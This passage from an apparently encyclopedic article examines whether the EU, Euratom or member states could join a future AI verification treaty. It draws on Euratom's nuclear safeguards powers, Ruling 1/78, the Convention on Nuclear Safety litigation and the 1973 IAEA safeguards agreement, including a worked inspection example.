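# Regional organizations as parties to arms control and AI treaties

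## Treaties, competence and parties that are not states

Regional organizations are bodies that neighbouring states set up by treaty, and a few of them can join other treaties in their own name. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and its member states without nuclear weapons are parties to an agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that those states' nuclear material is not used in bombs. On 15 May 2026, the European Union ratified the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence without its member states (Council of Europe, 2026). Of these two agreements, only the Euratom one, which covers uranium and plutonium, provides for inspectors. If countries ever agree on a treaty with international checks on AI, the 27 member states, the EU, or some combination of the two will have to join it for Europe. Most arms control treaties do not allow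 this choice, because only states can join them.

### Becoming a party

A party to a treaty is a state or organization that has formally accepted the treaty's obligations and for which the treaty is in force. Parties vote at meetings, answer to the other parties for breaches and, if the treaty provides for inspections, must give inspectors access. This last duty is awkward for the European Union because whoever promises access must have the legal power to make a company or laboratory grant it, and the EU shares that power with its member states.

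Joining a treaty takes several steps, which news reports often run together. The AI convention went through most of them in under four years. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), a committee of the Council of Europe negotiated the text between June 2022 and March 2024, and the organization's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. Adoption fixes the wording but does not bind anyone to it. The EU signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the same day as ten states, including the United Kingdom and the United States. Signing a treaty of this kind announces an intention to join. Until it joins, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not have to carry the treaty out.

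Before the EU can join a treaty, it must make a final internal decision to accept it, which EU law calls "conclusion". Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main founding treaties, sets out the procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes a proposal. The European Parliament then gives or refuses its consent if the treaty covers a field where Parliament also passes laws by the ordinary procedure. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, makes the decision, normally by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament consented to the AI convention on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council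 of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) followed on 21 April.

Ratification is the external counterpart of that decision, a formal notice to the other participants that the state or organization accepts the treaty. The treaty may still have no effect, since most treaties enter into force only after a set number of ratifications. The AI convention needs five, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and then a waiting period of three months or slightly more. Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the EU's signature and ratification 20 months apart, with no date of entry into force beside them. It also lists Canada and Japan as having signed in February 2025 but not ratified, and a signatory may never ratify.

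### Why an organization can make treaties at all

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. States have it automatically, but an organization has it only if its founders granted it, either explicitly or by assigning tasks that the organization could not perform without it. In 1949 the International Court of Justice inferred the United Nations' personality from its tasks, although the UN Charter contains no general grant of international personality, and advised that the organization could claim compensation for the killing in Jerusalem of its mediator, Folke Bernadotte. The EU and Euratom have explicit grants of legal personality, in Article 47 of the Treaty on European Union and Article 184 of the Euratom Treaty respectively.

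Legal personality determines whether an organization can make treaties, but not on which subjects. A state may sign a treaty on any subject, but under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act only where its member states have conferred power on it. For every treaty, its lawyers must therefore find an article in the founding treaties that covers the subject. For the AI convention, the European Commission relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the internal market and is also the main basis of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems.

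The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 covers only treaties between states. A second Vienna convention, from 1986, applies nearly the same rules to treaties that organizations make with states or with one another. Under its Article 6, an organization's capacity to conclude treaties depends on that organization's own rules, which limit the EU to the powers its member states have conferred on it. The 1986 convention enters into force only once 35 states have joined it, and organizations that ratify it do not count towards that total. In 2025 it was still not in force because too few states had joined.

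The gap is less important than it may seem, because much of the 1986 text restates customary law, meaning practice that states already treat as obligatory, and the 1969 convention preserves the legal force of agreements with organizations. The EU has concluded hundreds of treaties on that basis. Neither convention gives an organization the right to join a treaty that other countries have written. That depends on the treaty's final clauses, and an AI treaty open only to "states" would exclude the EU, however broad its internal powers.

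### The EU, Euratom and the Council of Europe

The EU is a union of 27 states with institutions that pass laws directly applicable in all of them. Euratom dates from 1957 and deals with civil nuclear energy. It has the same 27 members and works through the same Commission and Council, so people mistake it for a department of the EU, but it is a separate legal person with its own founding treaty. Its powers are limited to nuclear matters, so it could not join an AI treaty, but it matters here as a precedent.

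The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, and is older and larger. Based in Strasbourg, it works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its members include the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. It cannot legislate, but it drafts conventions that countries may choose to ratify. CADE Project's *Council of Europe adopts first-ever international treaty on AI* counts 46 member states and lists the EU separately among the participants in drafting the AI convention, along with 11 non-member countries. Two EU institutions have similar names: the European Council, where the heads of state and government of the EU countries meet, and the Council of the EU, where their ministers meet.

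### Exclusive and shared competence

"Competence" is the EU's word for the legal power to act on a subject, and it comes in two main kinds. Exclusive competence belongs to the EU alone, so member states may act only if the EU authorizes them. Trade policy is the standard example. Germany cannot negotiate car tariffs with Japan, and the EU-Japan trade agreement that took effect in 2019 has no member state as a party. Lawyers call a treaty like this an EU-only agreement.

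The EU and its member states both hold shared competence, and member states may exercise it as long as the EU has not. Environmental policy is one example. The EU and all its member states are parties to the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which makes it a mixed agreement. When a treaty covers some matters within the EU's competence and others within its members' competence, joining together lets them cover the whole treaty.

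The line between the two kinds of competence can move. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU also gains exclusive competence over a treaty that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The European Commission, following the EU's Court of Justice, takes this to include a treaty whose subject EU law already largely covers. The reasoning is that EU rules would soon stop being uniform if each member state could promise foreign governments something different. The founding treaties make trade an exclusive competence, but AI could become one, at least in part, through the laws the EU has passed on it. The Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states, which counts against exclusive EU competence.

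### What a verification treaty for AI would check

Verification means gathering evidence that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Under nuclear safeguards, states keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare those accounts with the material in storage. An AI treaty would also need something to count, most likely the specialized chips in data centres, the computing power used to train a model, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, perhaps along with reports of serious incidents. Europe does little of this at present, even for its own law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter from three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which says that the most demanding EU obligations rest on what AI companies declare about themselves. The letter urges the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims,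 such as those about computing use and test results. Data centres stay in one place, while a model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. That is a reason to expect inspections to start at data centres, which raises the question of who in Europe can order access to them.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

No global AI verification treaty existed, and no government had opened formal negotiations on one, though there were several calls for something similar. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, closed a summit in Barbados by asking states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models among its proposed contents. Guterres wanted states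 to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes agreement on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements as a possible starting point.

A day later, Guterres came closer to calling for verification. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". In the same speech he repeated his call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but for frontier AI (the most advanced models) he used only the word "framework", which could mean a treaty or voluntary guidelines. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will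 inherit the one-year deadline.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham pledged to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its four guardrails are human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on how developers manage those risks, and use for good purposes. The announcement does not specify the compact's legal form. The EU would take part in the talks as a G20 member in its own right, but it does not need the legal powers to join a treaty in order to take part in a political forum.

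The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the only one of these initiatives to have produced a signed text. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting where it was agreed on 9 November. It is a declaration signed by companies as well as governments, and it sets no binding limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that it contains no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The declaration barely mentions verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's version, cites an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits verification.

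The EU was not among the first signatories. The Canadian list of 9 November has six countries. A longer one, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) of 10 November, has nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Three of those are EU member states, but the EU itself is on neither list. The declaration stayed open, and by 23 November Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government, as allAfrica reported, so the EU may have signed later. Despite the EU's absence at the start, Brussels has renewed its push for a global AI pact and is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk, who relays a Financial Times report.

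There are four views on who should join for Europe if one of these efforts becomes a treaty with inspections. They differ on how much legal power the EU has over AI, whether other countries would accept it as a party, and how long joining would take and how many consents it would need. One view is that states should join the treaty, while a regional inspectorate modelled on Euratom's joins only the separate agreement on inspections. A more traditional view is that only states should be parties, as in most of arms control, because they command the armed forces and the security services. A third is that the EU and its member states should join together, as they did for the Paris climate agreement, so that every obligation falls within the powers of one or the other. The fourth is that the EU should join alone, as it did when it ratified the AI convention, to avoid the need for 27 national ratifications.

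## Euratom's legal power to conclude agreements with the IAEA

Euratom can promise the IAEA access to nuclear sites because its founding treaty gives it its own inspectors and an express power to make treaties. A similar body for AI would need both. Euratom's powers come from a few articles in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, the current text of the 1957 treaty, and two court cases have tested the scope of those articles.

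### Euratom's own inspections

Article 2(e) requires Euratom to ensure, "by appropriate supervision", that nuclear materials do not go to purposes "other than those for which they are intended". Inspectors therefore check whether users' handling of nuclear material matches what they have declared. The founders discussed but did not adopt a ban on nuclear weapons, and they exempted material for military use from the inspections, according to *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU* (Södersten, 2019), a study for Sweden's radiation safety regulator.

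Euratom began its inspections mainly for economic reasons. In the 1950s the United States was the world's leading supplier of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), and its agreements with buyers included a right to inspect. Södersten explains that such a clause would have infringed Euratom's sovereignty, and that Euratom could avoid it by running its own system. Euratom's inspections also made it harder for any of the six founding members, West Germany in particular, to develop nuclear weapons in secret. Europe had a regional inspectorate about a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 led to the IAEA's present system.

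Articles 77 to 83 set out how the inspections work. Companies and laboratories that handle nuclear material must describe their installations to the European Commission and keep records of the material they use and produce. The Commission may send inspectors to check. It must consult a member state before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before the same inspector's later visits. Inspectors have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. National officials may accompany inspectors but not delay them.

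If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The member state's authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

Article 83 lets the Commission punish companies directly. The mildest sanction is a warning. The Commission can also withdraw financial or technical assistance, place a company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. An appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders otherwise. If a member state is responsible, the Commission can set it a deadline and then go to the Court without the preliminary steps EU law normally requires.

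These are strong powers by EU standards. Södersten compares them with the Commission's powers in competition law, where the Commission must suspect an infringement before it investigates. Euratom's inspectors need no suspicion, and they can also inspect wholly state-owned operators. In 2014, Euratom's 161 inspectors carried out 1,234 inspections. The system does not depend on national inspectorates. Member states may keep their own safeguards authorities, as Sweden and Finland do, but Germany and Spain have none.

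Article 77 requires the Commission to check that nuclear material stays in its declared use and to ensure compliance with any safeguards commitments Euratom has made to another country or an international organization. This provision dates from the 1957 treaty, so Euratom was evidently expected to make such commitments from the start. When it did, the Commission changed the rules for operators to match, replacing its safeguards regulation in 1976, after Euratom's agreement with the IAEA, and again in 2005 to meet new IAEA reporting requirements. Those regulations apply directly to companies, so no national parliament had to pass a law to impose the new reporting duties.

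### The power to make treaties

Article 101 allows Euratom, "within the limits of its powers and jurisdiction", to conclude agreements with non-member countries, international organizations and foreign nationals. The Commission negotiates on instructions from the Council, then concludes the agreement once the Council has approved it by qualified majority. Parliament has no part in this procedure, whereas the EU needed Parliament's consent for the AI convention. If an agreement needs no action by the Council and fits within the existing budget, the Commission can conclude it alone as long as it keeps the Council informed.

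Euratom has used this power to conclude a 1973 safeguards agreement with the IAEA and an agreement with Canada, which appears in the legislation database Lexaris. Under the agreement with Canada, the two sides store plutonium and highly enriched uranium only on conditions they have agreed in writing. Euratom, rather than Canada, informs Euratom's member states of the required levels of physical protection.

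Article 102 covers mixed agreements, to which both Euratom and one or more of its member states are parties. A mixed agreement cannot enter into force until every member state concerned has told the Commission that the agreement has become applicable under its national law, so a delay in one national parliament can delay the agreement for all of them.

Article 103 covers agreements that member states want to make themselves. If a draft touches on nuclear matters within Euratom's remit, the government must send it to the Commission, which has one month to comment on any clause that would impede the application of the Euratom Treaty. The government may not conclude the agreement until it has satisfied the Commission's objections or complied with a ruling from the Court, which must rule urgently. The review therefore takes place while the text can still change. The most important judgment on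 Euratom's place in international agreements came from this procedure.

### Ruling 1/78

On 7 June 1978 Belgium asked the Court whether it could join a new convention if Euratom stayed out. Countries were negotiating the convention at the IAEA to protect civil nuclear material, plants and shipments from theft and sabotage. It would require them to guard the material, to meet minimum standards when importing, exporting or transporting it, and to prosecute or extradite thieves. The draft's final clauses let only states become parties. Belgium had already proposed an amendment to let organizations such as Euratom join.

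The European Court of Justice replied on 14 November 1978 in Ruling 1/78, translated into Latvian as *Nolēmums 1/78* (1978). It first had to address the argument that the convention fell entirely outside Euratom's safeguards. On a narrow reading, safeguards only check that holders of nuclear material use it as declared, whereas guards and fences keep out people who have no right to the material. If that reading was correct, Euratom's safeguards powers gave it no claim to take part in the convention.

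The judges accepted some of this, agreeing that the dangers of theft and sabotage had seemed less real to the negotiators in 1957 and that Euratom's existing checks could not cover every duty in the draft. But Article 2(e) of the Euratom Treaty concerns the diversion of nuclear material, however it happens, and the treaty's preamble refers to eliminating hazards to the public. The Court concluded that the term "safeguards" was broad enough to include physical protection.

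It added that the states' position would have failed even on the narrow reading. Euratom had to supervise nuclear material centrally and keep its promises to other countries. If the member states took on broad, undefined protective duties without Euratom, they might start supervising the same companies under different rules.

Euratom had a further claim based on trade in nuclear material, because its Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for the supply of ores and nuclear fuels, with some exceptions, such as small quantities for research. Member states would have intruded on that right if they had accepted the convention's conditions on imports and exports without Euratom. The Court considered that the exceptions did not change this, because even exempt material stays under some form of Euratom supervision. Article 195 did not change it either. That article requires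 Euratom to respect national rules on access to nuclear material that protect public order or health, but the Court held that it does not divide powers between Euratom and its members.

The Court also relied on ownership, which the Commission and the Council had hardly considered in their earlier discussions. Under Article 86, Euratom owns all the "special fissile materials" that are subject to its safeguards, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. This ownership is unusual because companies have an unlimited right to use and consume material they have lawfully acquired, and they bear any gain or loss in its value. Even so, the Court found that Euratom keeps the final right to dispose of the material, and that when a new danger arises, the owner is mainly responsible for responding. National law decides who owns the buildings around the material, so ownership supported Euratom's claim to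 help protect plutonium but not its claim to help protect the whole power station.

A more general argument, which did not depend on fuel contracts or property, was that once member states have transferred a power to Euratom, they cannot use their own treaty to tell Euratom how to exercise it, even if they all act together. The convention would work across Europe only if Euratom complied with it, which required Euratom to accept the obligations in its own name.

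However, Euratom did not have all the necessary powers. Criminal prosecution and extradition belonged to the member states, while the duties to guard and recover material involved both Euratom and the member states. The Court therefore held that member states could join the convention only if Euratom also became a party for the matters within its own powers. Euratom and the member states would have to work closely together in negotiating, joining and carrying out the convention, and the Court pointed to Article 102 as the procedure. It saw no need to explain the division of powers to other countries, because the division was an internal matter and could change over time.

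The Court later applied some of this reasoning to the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. The summary of its Opinion 2/91 on BAILII, a free database of court decisions, draws a parallel with Article 103 and records the same need for close cooperation when an agreement falls partly within the Community's powers and partly within its members'. The arguments from ownership and the fuel monopoly could not apply to the Community, because they rest on articles found only in the Euratom Treaty.

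The ruling bound Euratom's members, but it could not oblige the United States or the Soviet Union to accept Euratom as a party. If the other negotiators had refused to change the final clauses, the member states' own law would have barred them from joining a convention against nuclear theft.

### The British government's reading

The ruling caused some unease in London, where MPs asked what it meant for Britain's nuclear material and defence sites. On 11 December 1978 the energy secretary, Tony Benn, replied that the government was studying the ruling and that its wider effects "may well not become clear for some time" (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1978). He called accountability to Parliament on nuclear matters "a vital national interest".

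The Foreign Office was more confident. Its minister John Tomlinson said the same day that the ruling appeared to have no implications for Britain's participation in the NPT (Hansard, 1978). He argued that the draft convention dealt with an area the NPT did not cover, and that Article 105 of the Euratom Treaty protects agreements a country made before joining Euratom. Britain had ratified the NPT in 1968 and joined Euratom in 1973. The second argument would be of little use for an AI verification treaty, because EU members would join it long after joining the EU.

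In January Benn gave the Commons a slightly fuller answer, saying that the Community "must be associated with member States in any acceptance" of the convention but that the Commission's exact role was still undecided (Hansard, 1979). "Associated" was a cautious word, since the Court had required Euratom to be a party. Benn also stressed that Britain remained responsible for protecting nuclear material on its territory and that nobody had suggested amending Euratom's safeguards regulation. The Conservative government that took office in May had not reached a decision by July, when its energy secretary, David Howell, said the issues were "complex" and ministers were still considering them (Hansard, 1979).

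### Joining the physical protection convention

Meanwhile, the Commission was trying to get Euratom into the convention. *Participation Euratom in the International Convention* (1979), a European Commission report to the Council, describes how the Commission raised the matter in February 1979 with only a partial mandate from the member states. In September it proposed a clause that would let Euratom join alongside its members, but participants at an informal meeting could not agree on the terms. A compromise came in October, less than a year after the ruling, following what the Commission called "extensive bargaining" among 58 states and Euratom.

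The result was a regional organization clause, which lets an organization join a treaty if its members have transferred powers to it on the treaty's subject. Under Article 18(4) of the convention, the organization must consist of sovereign states and have the power to negotiate, conclude and apply agreements in the field. It exercises the rights and carries out the duties of a state within its own powers, but it has no vote in addition to those of its members. It must list the articles that do not apply to it, but it does not have to explain how it divides the remaining work with its members. This suited Euratom and matched the Court's view that the division was an internal matter.

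Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, so the negotiators offered arbitration as an alternative for settling disputes. They made it available to all parties, which avoided a special procedure for disputes involving Euratom. They also narrowed the convention, applying its detailed protection standards to nuclear material in international transport, whereas the draft before the European Court of Justice had also covered nuclear plants.

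The Commission told the Council that Euratom and its member states should deposit their ratifications of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material at the same time, because their powers complemented each other and Article 102 of the Euratom Treaty applied. The convention entered into force in 1987. By June 2006, Euratom and 118 states, including all EU members, were parties, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 10 July 2007* (2007). That decision approved Euratom's accession to a version amended in 2005 to cover nuclear facilities as well.

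Euratom's share of the obligations also grew, consistent with the Court's 1978 remark that the division of powers could change over time. Under the Commission's 1979 draft declaration, Articles 7 to 13, on offences and criminal proceedings, did not apply to Euratom. In the 2007 declaration, the exclusions began at Article 8. Article 7 requires parties to punish theft and other offences, and the Council of the European Union reasoned that the penalties need not be criminal, so the article applied to Euratom "at least to some extent".

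### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Euratom's power to conclude the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which countries adopted at a conference convened by the IAEA in 1994, was less clear. The convention covers the licensing, siting, design and operation of nuclear power plants. The Euratom Treaty has no chapter on any of these, but it has one on protecting workers and the public from radiation. The Commission and the Council disagreed about how much of the convention that chapter covered.

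The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires more from a regional organization than the convention on physical protection does. An organization that joins must file a declaration of competence, stating for the other parties which treaty duties fall to it and how far its powers extend. In September 1994 the Commission proposed a declaration that listed most of the substantive articles on plant safety. The Council did not decide until December 1998, when it approved Euratom's accession but declared competence for only two provisions, one on limiting radiation exposure and the other on informing the public about emergencies. The Commission challenged this decision in court two months later. Euratom joined while the case was pending, and the convention entered into force for it on 30 April 2000.

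The Council argued that the member states had kept the power to regulate the opening and operation of nuclear plants. The Commission agreed that Euratom could not license a plant, but maintained that it could act on the radiation risk from one. In *Commission v Council* (Case C-29/99, 2002), the European Court of Justice largely sided with the Commission. It refused to draw an "artificial distinction" between protecting people's health and making sources of radiation safe, because protecting health requires controlling those sources. It then checked the convention article by article for a matching power in the Euratom Treaty.

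| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Subject | Euratom power that the Court relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | National safety laws and licensing | Setting radiation standards, including an authorization system that member states must apply (Articles 30 to 32) |
| Article 14 | Safety assessment and verification | Making recommendations to member states (Article 33) and checking their radiation monitoring facilities (Article 35) |
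| Article 16(1) and (3) | Emergency plans | Setting basic standards for emergency measures (Articles 30 and 32) |
| Article 17 | Choice of site | Reviewing national plans for disposing of radioactive waste (Article 37) |
| Articles 18 and 19 | Design, construction and operation | Making recommendations to member states (Article 33) |

The Court annulled the Council's declaration to the extent that it left these articles out. It rejected the rest of the Commission's case because the convention's opening articles contain no specific duties for which an organization would need competence. It also held that a declaration of competence must be complete, in the interest of the other parties. In Ruling 1/78, the Court had said that the division of powers did not concern the other parties. The two decisions differ because the later convention makes the declaration a condition of joining, which the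 Council had to respect once it approved accession.

The case shows how far a court can go in deriving external powers from internal ones. Euratom has no power to approve reactor designs, but it has competence under the convention's article on reactor design because it can recommend safety rules to governments. That is enough because parties may carry out the convention through non-binding measures as well as laws. A court could read an AI treaty just as generously if the treaty asked parties to encourage good practice, but not if it required them to admit foreign inspectors to a data centre, because a recommendation does not oblige anyone to admit them.

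The judgment also did not establish that Euratom could have joined alone. The European Court of Justice dealt with shared powers throughout, and the Commission never claimed that Euratom's powers were exclusive. All 15 member states at the time were also parties to the convention.

### What Euratom has that the EU lacks for AI

Euratom has an express power to make treaties, tied to its task of supervising nuclear material. Article 2(e) assigns it that task, Article 81 gives it inspectors, Article 101 lets it make agreements, and Article 77 makes the Commission responsible for compliance with the safeguards commitments in them. The EU's founding treaties contain no comparable set of provisions for AI. Article 114, the legal basis for joining the AI convention, mentions neither AI nor inspections. The EU can still acquire treaty powers by inference, as the Court accepted in 1971 in ERTA, a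 case about road transport. According to the summary published by CVCE, a research centre on European integration, the Community's authority to make treaties does not come only from express grants. But an inferred power depends on what EU legislation on the subject contains, and the EU would have to find in that legislation the right to inspect that Euratom has had since 1957.

Euratom also owns the special fissile material that its inspectors check, whereas no EU law makes the EU the owner of the AI chips on its territory or of the models that companies train on them. This is probably the less serious gap. The Court treated ownership as a strong reason for Euratom to join the physical protection convention, but its findings on safeguards and transferred powers supported the same result, and Article 81 gives Euratom's inspectors a right of entry regardless of who owns the building. Ownership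 matters more after an inspection. If a company breaks the rules, Euratom can take away plutonium that it already owns. If the EU removed chips from a data centre, it would be taking someone else's property and would need a law that allowed it to do so.

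## First view: states join the treaty, a regional inspectorate joins the inspection agreement

On this view, European states would join an AI treaty in their own names, and a regional inspectorate would sign only the separate agreement on how inspections work. A promise not to train or deploy certain systems concerns national security, so governments would make it themselves. Inspecting data centres is a more practical problem that requires a right of entry companies cannot refuse, records in a common format, and staff who can trace equipment across borders inside a single market. One regional body could provide all of this for all 27 countries, including small ones that would struggle to hire enough specialists. The treaty's drafters would also avoid arguing over whether an organization may become a party and how many votes it gets.

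Nuclear safeguards in Europe have worked this way since 1977. Every EU country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Euratom does not, but it is a party to the agreement under which the IAEA inspects nuclear plants in 26 of those countries.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty left room for Euratom

The NPT recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III(1) to accept IAEA safeguards on its peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty leaves the terms of inspection to separate agreements with the IAEA, which Article III(4) allows states to conclude "either individually or together with other States".

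The second half of that phrase exists because Euratom's members wanted to preserve their own safeguards system and suggested letting groups of states act together, as Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The phrase does not mention organizations, and read literally it only lets several states sign one agreement. When Euratom's members signed the NPT, they therefore declared that the inspection agreement would have to be between the IAEA, the states and Euratom, and that it must leave the states' and Euratom's existing rights and obligations intact.

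Other governments argued for much of the 1960s over whether to trust Euratom's inspections, but the NPT did not need a clause on regional organizations to settle the matter. An AI treaty could likewise require each party to conclude an inspection agreement, alone or with others. The EU or a new European agency could then sign that agreement later without being a party to the treaty. Mentioning regional bodies explicitly in the treaty would make a dispute at that stage less likely.

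### What each party promises

Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Specialists call it INFCIRC/193, after the IAEA circular that contains it. The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973). The agreement entered into force on 21 February 1977, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark*, which also lists the 19 countries that have joined since, from Greece to Croatia. France is the only EU member that is not a party to it.

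In Article 1, the states accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use on their territory or under their control. In Article 3, Euratom undertakes, in applying its own safeguards, to cooperate with the IAEA to establish that nobody has diverted this material to weapons. Euratom promises inspections, accounts and reports, all of which its founding treaty empowers it to provide. It does not promise that Germany will never build a bomb, which it could not prevent by law or force.

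Article 3 also requires the IAEA to verify Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations. But the IAEA must also take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is, and Article 31 requires it to make full use of that system. These requirements are in some tension, since the IAEA makes fewer measurements of its own when it accepts Euratom's. Article 81 lists what the IAEA should consider when deciding how much to inspect, including whether plant operators are independent of Euratom's safeguards, how promptly Euratom reports, and whether Euratom's reports agree with the IAEA's own results.

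The other duties fall to Euratom, to the state concerned, or to both:

| Duty under the 1973 agreement | Who carries it out |
|---|---|
| Giving the IAEA design information, accounts and reports (Articles 8, 42 and 59) | Euratom |
| Accepting the IAEA's choice of individual inspectors (Article 9) | Euratom and the states |
| Granting inspectors immunities and visas (Articles 10 and 86) | The states |
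| Telling the IAEA about material leaving safeguards for a permitted military use (Article 14) | Euratom and the state, with assurances from the state |
| Agreeing the detailed procedures for each plant (Article 39) | Euratom, with the IAEA |
| Paying for the work (Article 15) | Each party for its own share |

Article 14 deals with permitted military uses, a problem that an AI treaty would also have. The NPT bans nuclear weapons but not every military use of nuclear material, so a state may withdraw uranium from safeguards for uses such as fuelling a submarine. It must assure the IAEA that the uranium will not go into weapons and that its use will not break any earlier promise to keep it peaceful. The state and the IAEA agree on matters such as timing and reporting, but the IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or learn its secrets. If an AI treaty allowed some military uses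 of large data centres, only the government concerned could give such assurances, because a civilian inspectorate would not know enough to vouch for them.

The agreement lasts as long as the states are parties to the NPT, so Euratom's obligations depend on a treaty it has not joined. New EU members can join the agreement without renegotiating the text. Under Article 23, the country notifies the IAEA that it has completed its own procedures, and Euratom notifies the IAEA that it is ready to apply safeguards there. Any earlier agreement between that country and the IAEA is then suspended rather than terminated.

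### An inspection of a fuel plant

A protocol attached to the agreement divides the work between the two inspectorates. Its effect is easiest to see at a single site, such as an imaginary Spanish plant that makes 400 tonnes of reactor fuel a year from uranium enriched to 4%. (Enrichment is the share of the uranium made up of the isotopes that most readily sustain a chain reaction.)

Before any uranium arrives, the operator describes the plant to Euratom, which passes the description to the IAEA. The two examine it together. They divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves, and choose the points where inspectors will take measurements. On routine visits, IAEA inspectors may only go to these points and look at the plant's records. If a production step involves trade secrets, Euratom or Spain can ask for a separate zone around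 it.

The agreement then limits inspection time at the plant. It measures material in "effective kilograms", which give more weight to uranium that is closer to weapons grade. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, this is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the plant's annual output counts as 400,000 × 0.04², or 640 effective kilograms. The limit for a plant of this type is 100 inspector-days a year plus 0.4 for each effective kilogram, which comes to 356. If it handled the same number of effective kilograms of plutonium, the limit would be 30 × √640, or about 759 inspector-days. The limit for a reactor is 50. Euratom and the IAEA agree on a figure for each plant within these limits, taking Euratom's own inspections into account. An AI agreement would need a comparable unit, perhaps based on computing power, so that inspectors don't spend as long at a small university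 cluster as at the largest data centres.

While the plant is running, the operator reports its stocks and shipments to Euratom, not directly to the IAEA. New reporting rules have applied since July 2025, and the European Commission's *New Euratom Safeguards Regulation* (2025) describes them as taking a more graded approach. Euratom checks the figures, enters them in its central accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly report of all changes.

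Before an inspection, Euratom tells the IAEA the number, type and contents of the items it plans to check. The IAEA uses this information to decide whether to attend. It must normally give a week's notice for a plant like this one, or 24 hours if the plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. It may also carry out some routine inspections, chosen at random, without notice.

Under the 1973 text, both teams are at the plant together. Euratom's inspectors select containers at random, check the measurements and take samples. The IAEA's inspectors watch, check that the instruments are calibrated, and receive samples from the same containers for analysis. They make additional checks where the plant's detailed procedures provide for them, or where an unforeseen need is "essential and urgent" and observation would not be enough. They may not operate equipment or give orders to the plant's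 staff. Spanish officials may accompany them on the same terms as Euratom's inspectors.

Afterwards, Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers from the inspection. For inspections that the IAEA did not attend, it sends a report. The main result is a figure called "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock as measured

Suppose the plant began the year with 60,000 kilograms of uranium, received 400,000, shipped 395,000 as fuel and discarded 1,000 as measured waste. Its books should show 64,000 kilograms. If the inspectors find 63,985, then 15 kilograms are unaccounted for. A gap like this can arise without theft, because scales and samples are never exact and some uranium sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA therefore reports the missing amount with its margin of error.

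This method does not work for AI models, because copying a model does not reduce any stock. Inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel, at least while the chips stay in declared buildings.

### If the IAEA cannot rule out diversion

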